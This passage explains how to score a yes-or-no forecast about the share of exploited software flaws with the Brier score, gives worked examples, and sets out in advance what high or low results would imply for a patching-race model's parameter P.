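The yes-or-no version can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 34% scores 0.12 if the share stays at or below 40% and 0.44 if it goes above, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so forecasters should fill in the same template each year and for other quantities, such as Google's monthly count of exploited flaws.

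The forecaster should also write down in advance what each result would mean for the model. A share above 50% would suggest that the backlog has begun to lengthen P, and a model with a fixed P would no longer be adequate. A share below 20% would be the first large sign that owners are installing patches faster, and would justify lowering P in the race formula before the next forecast.
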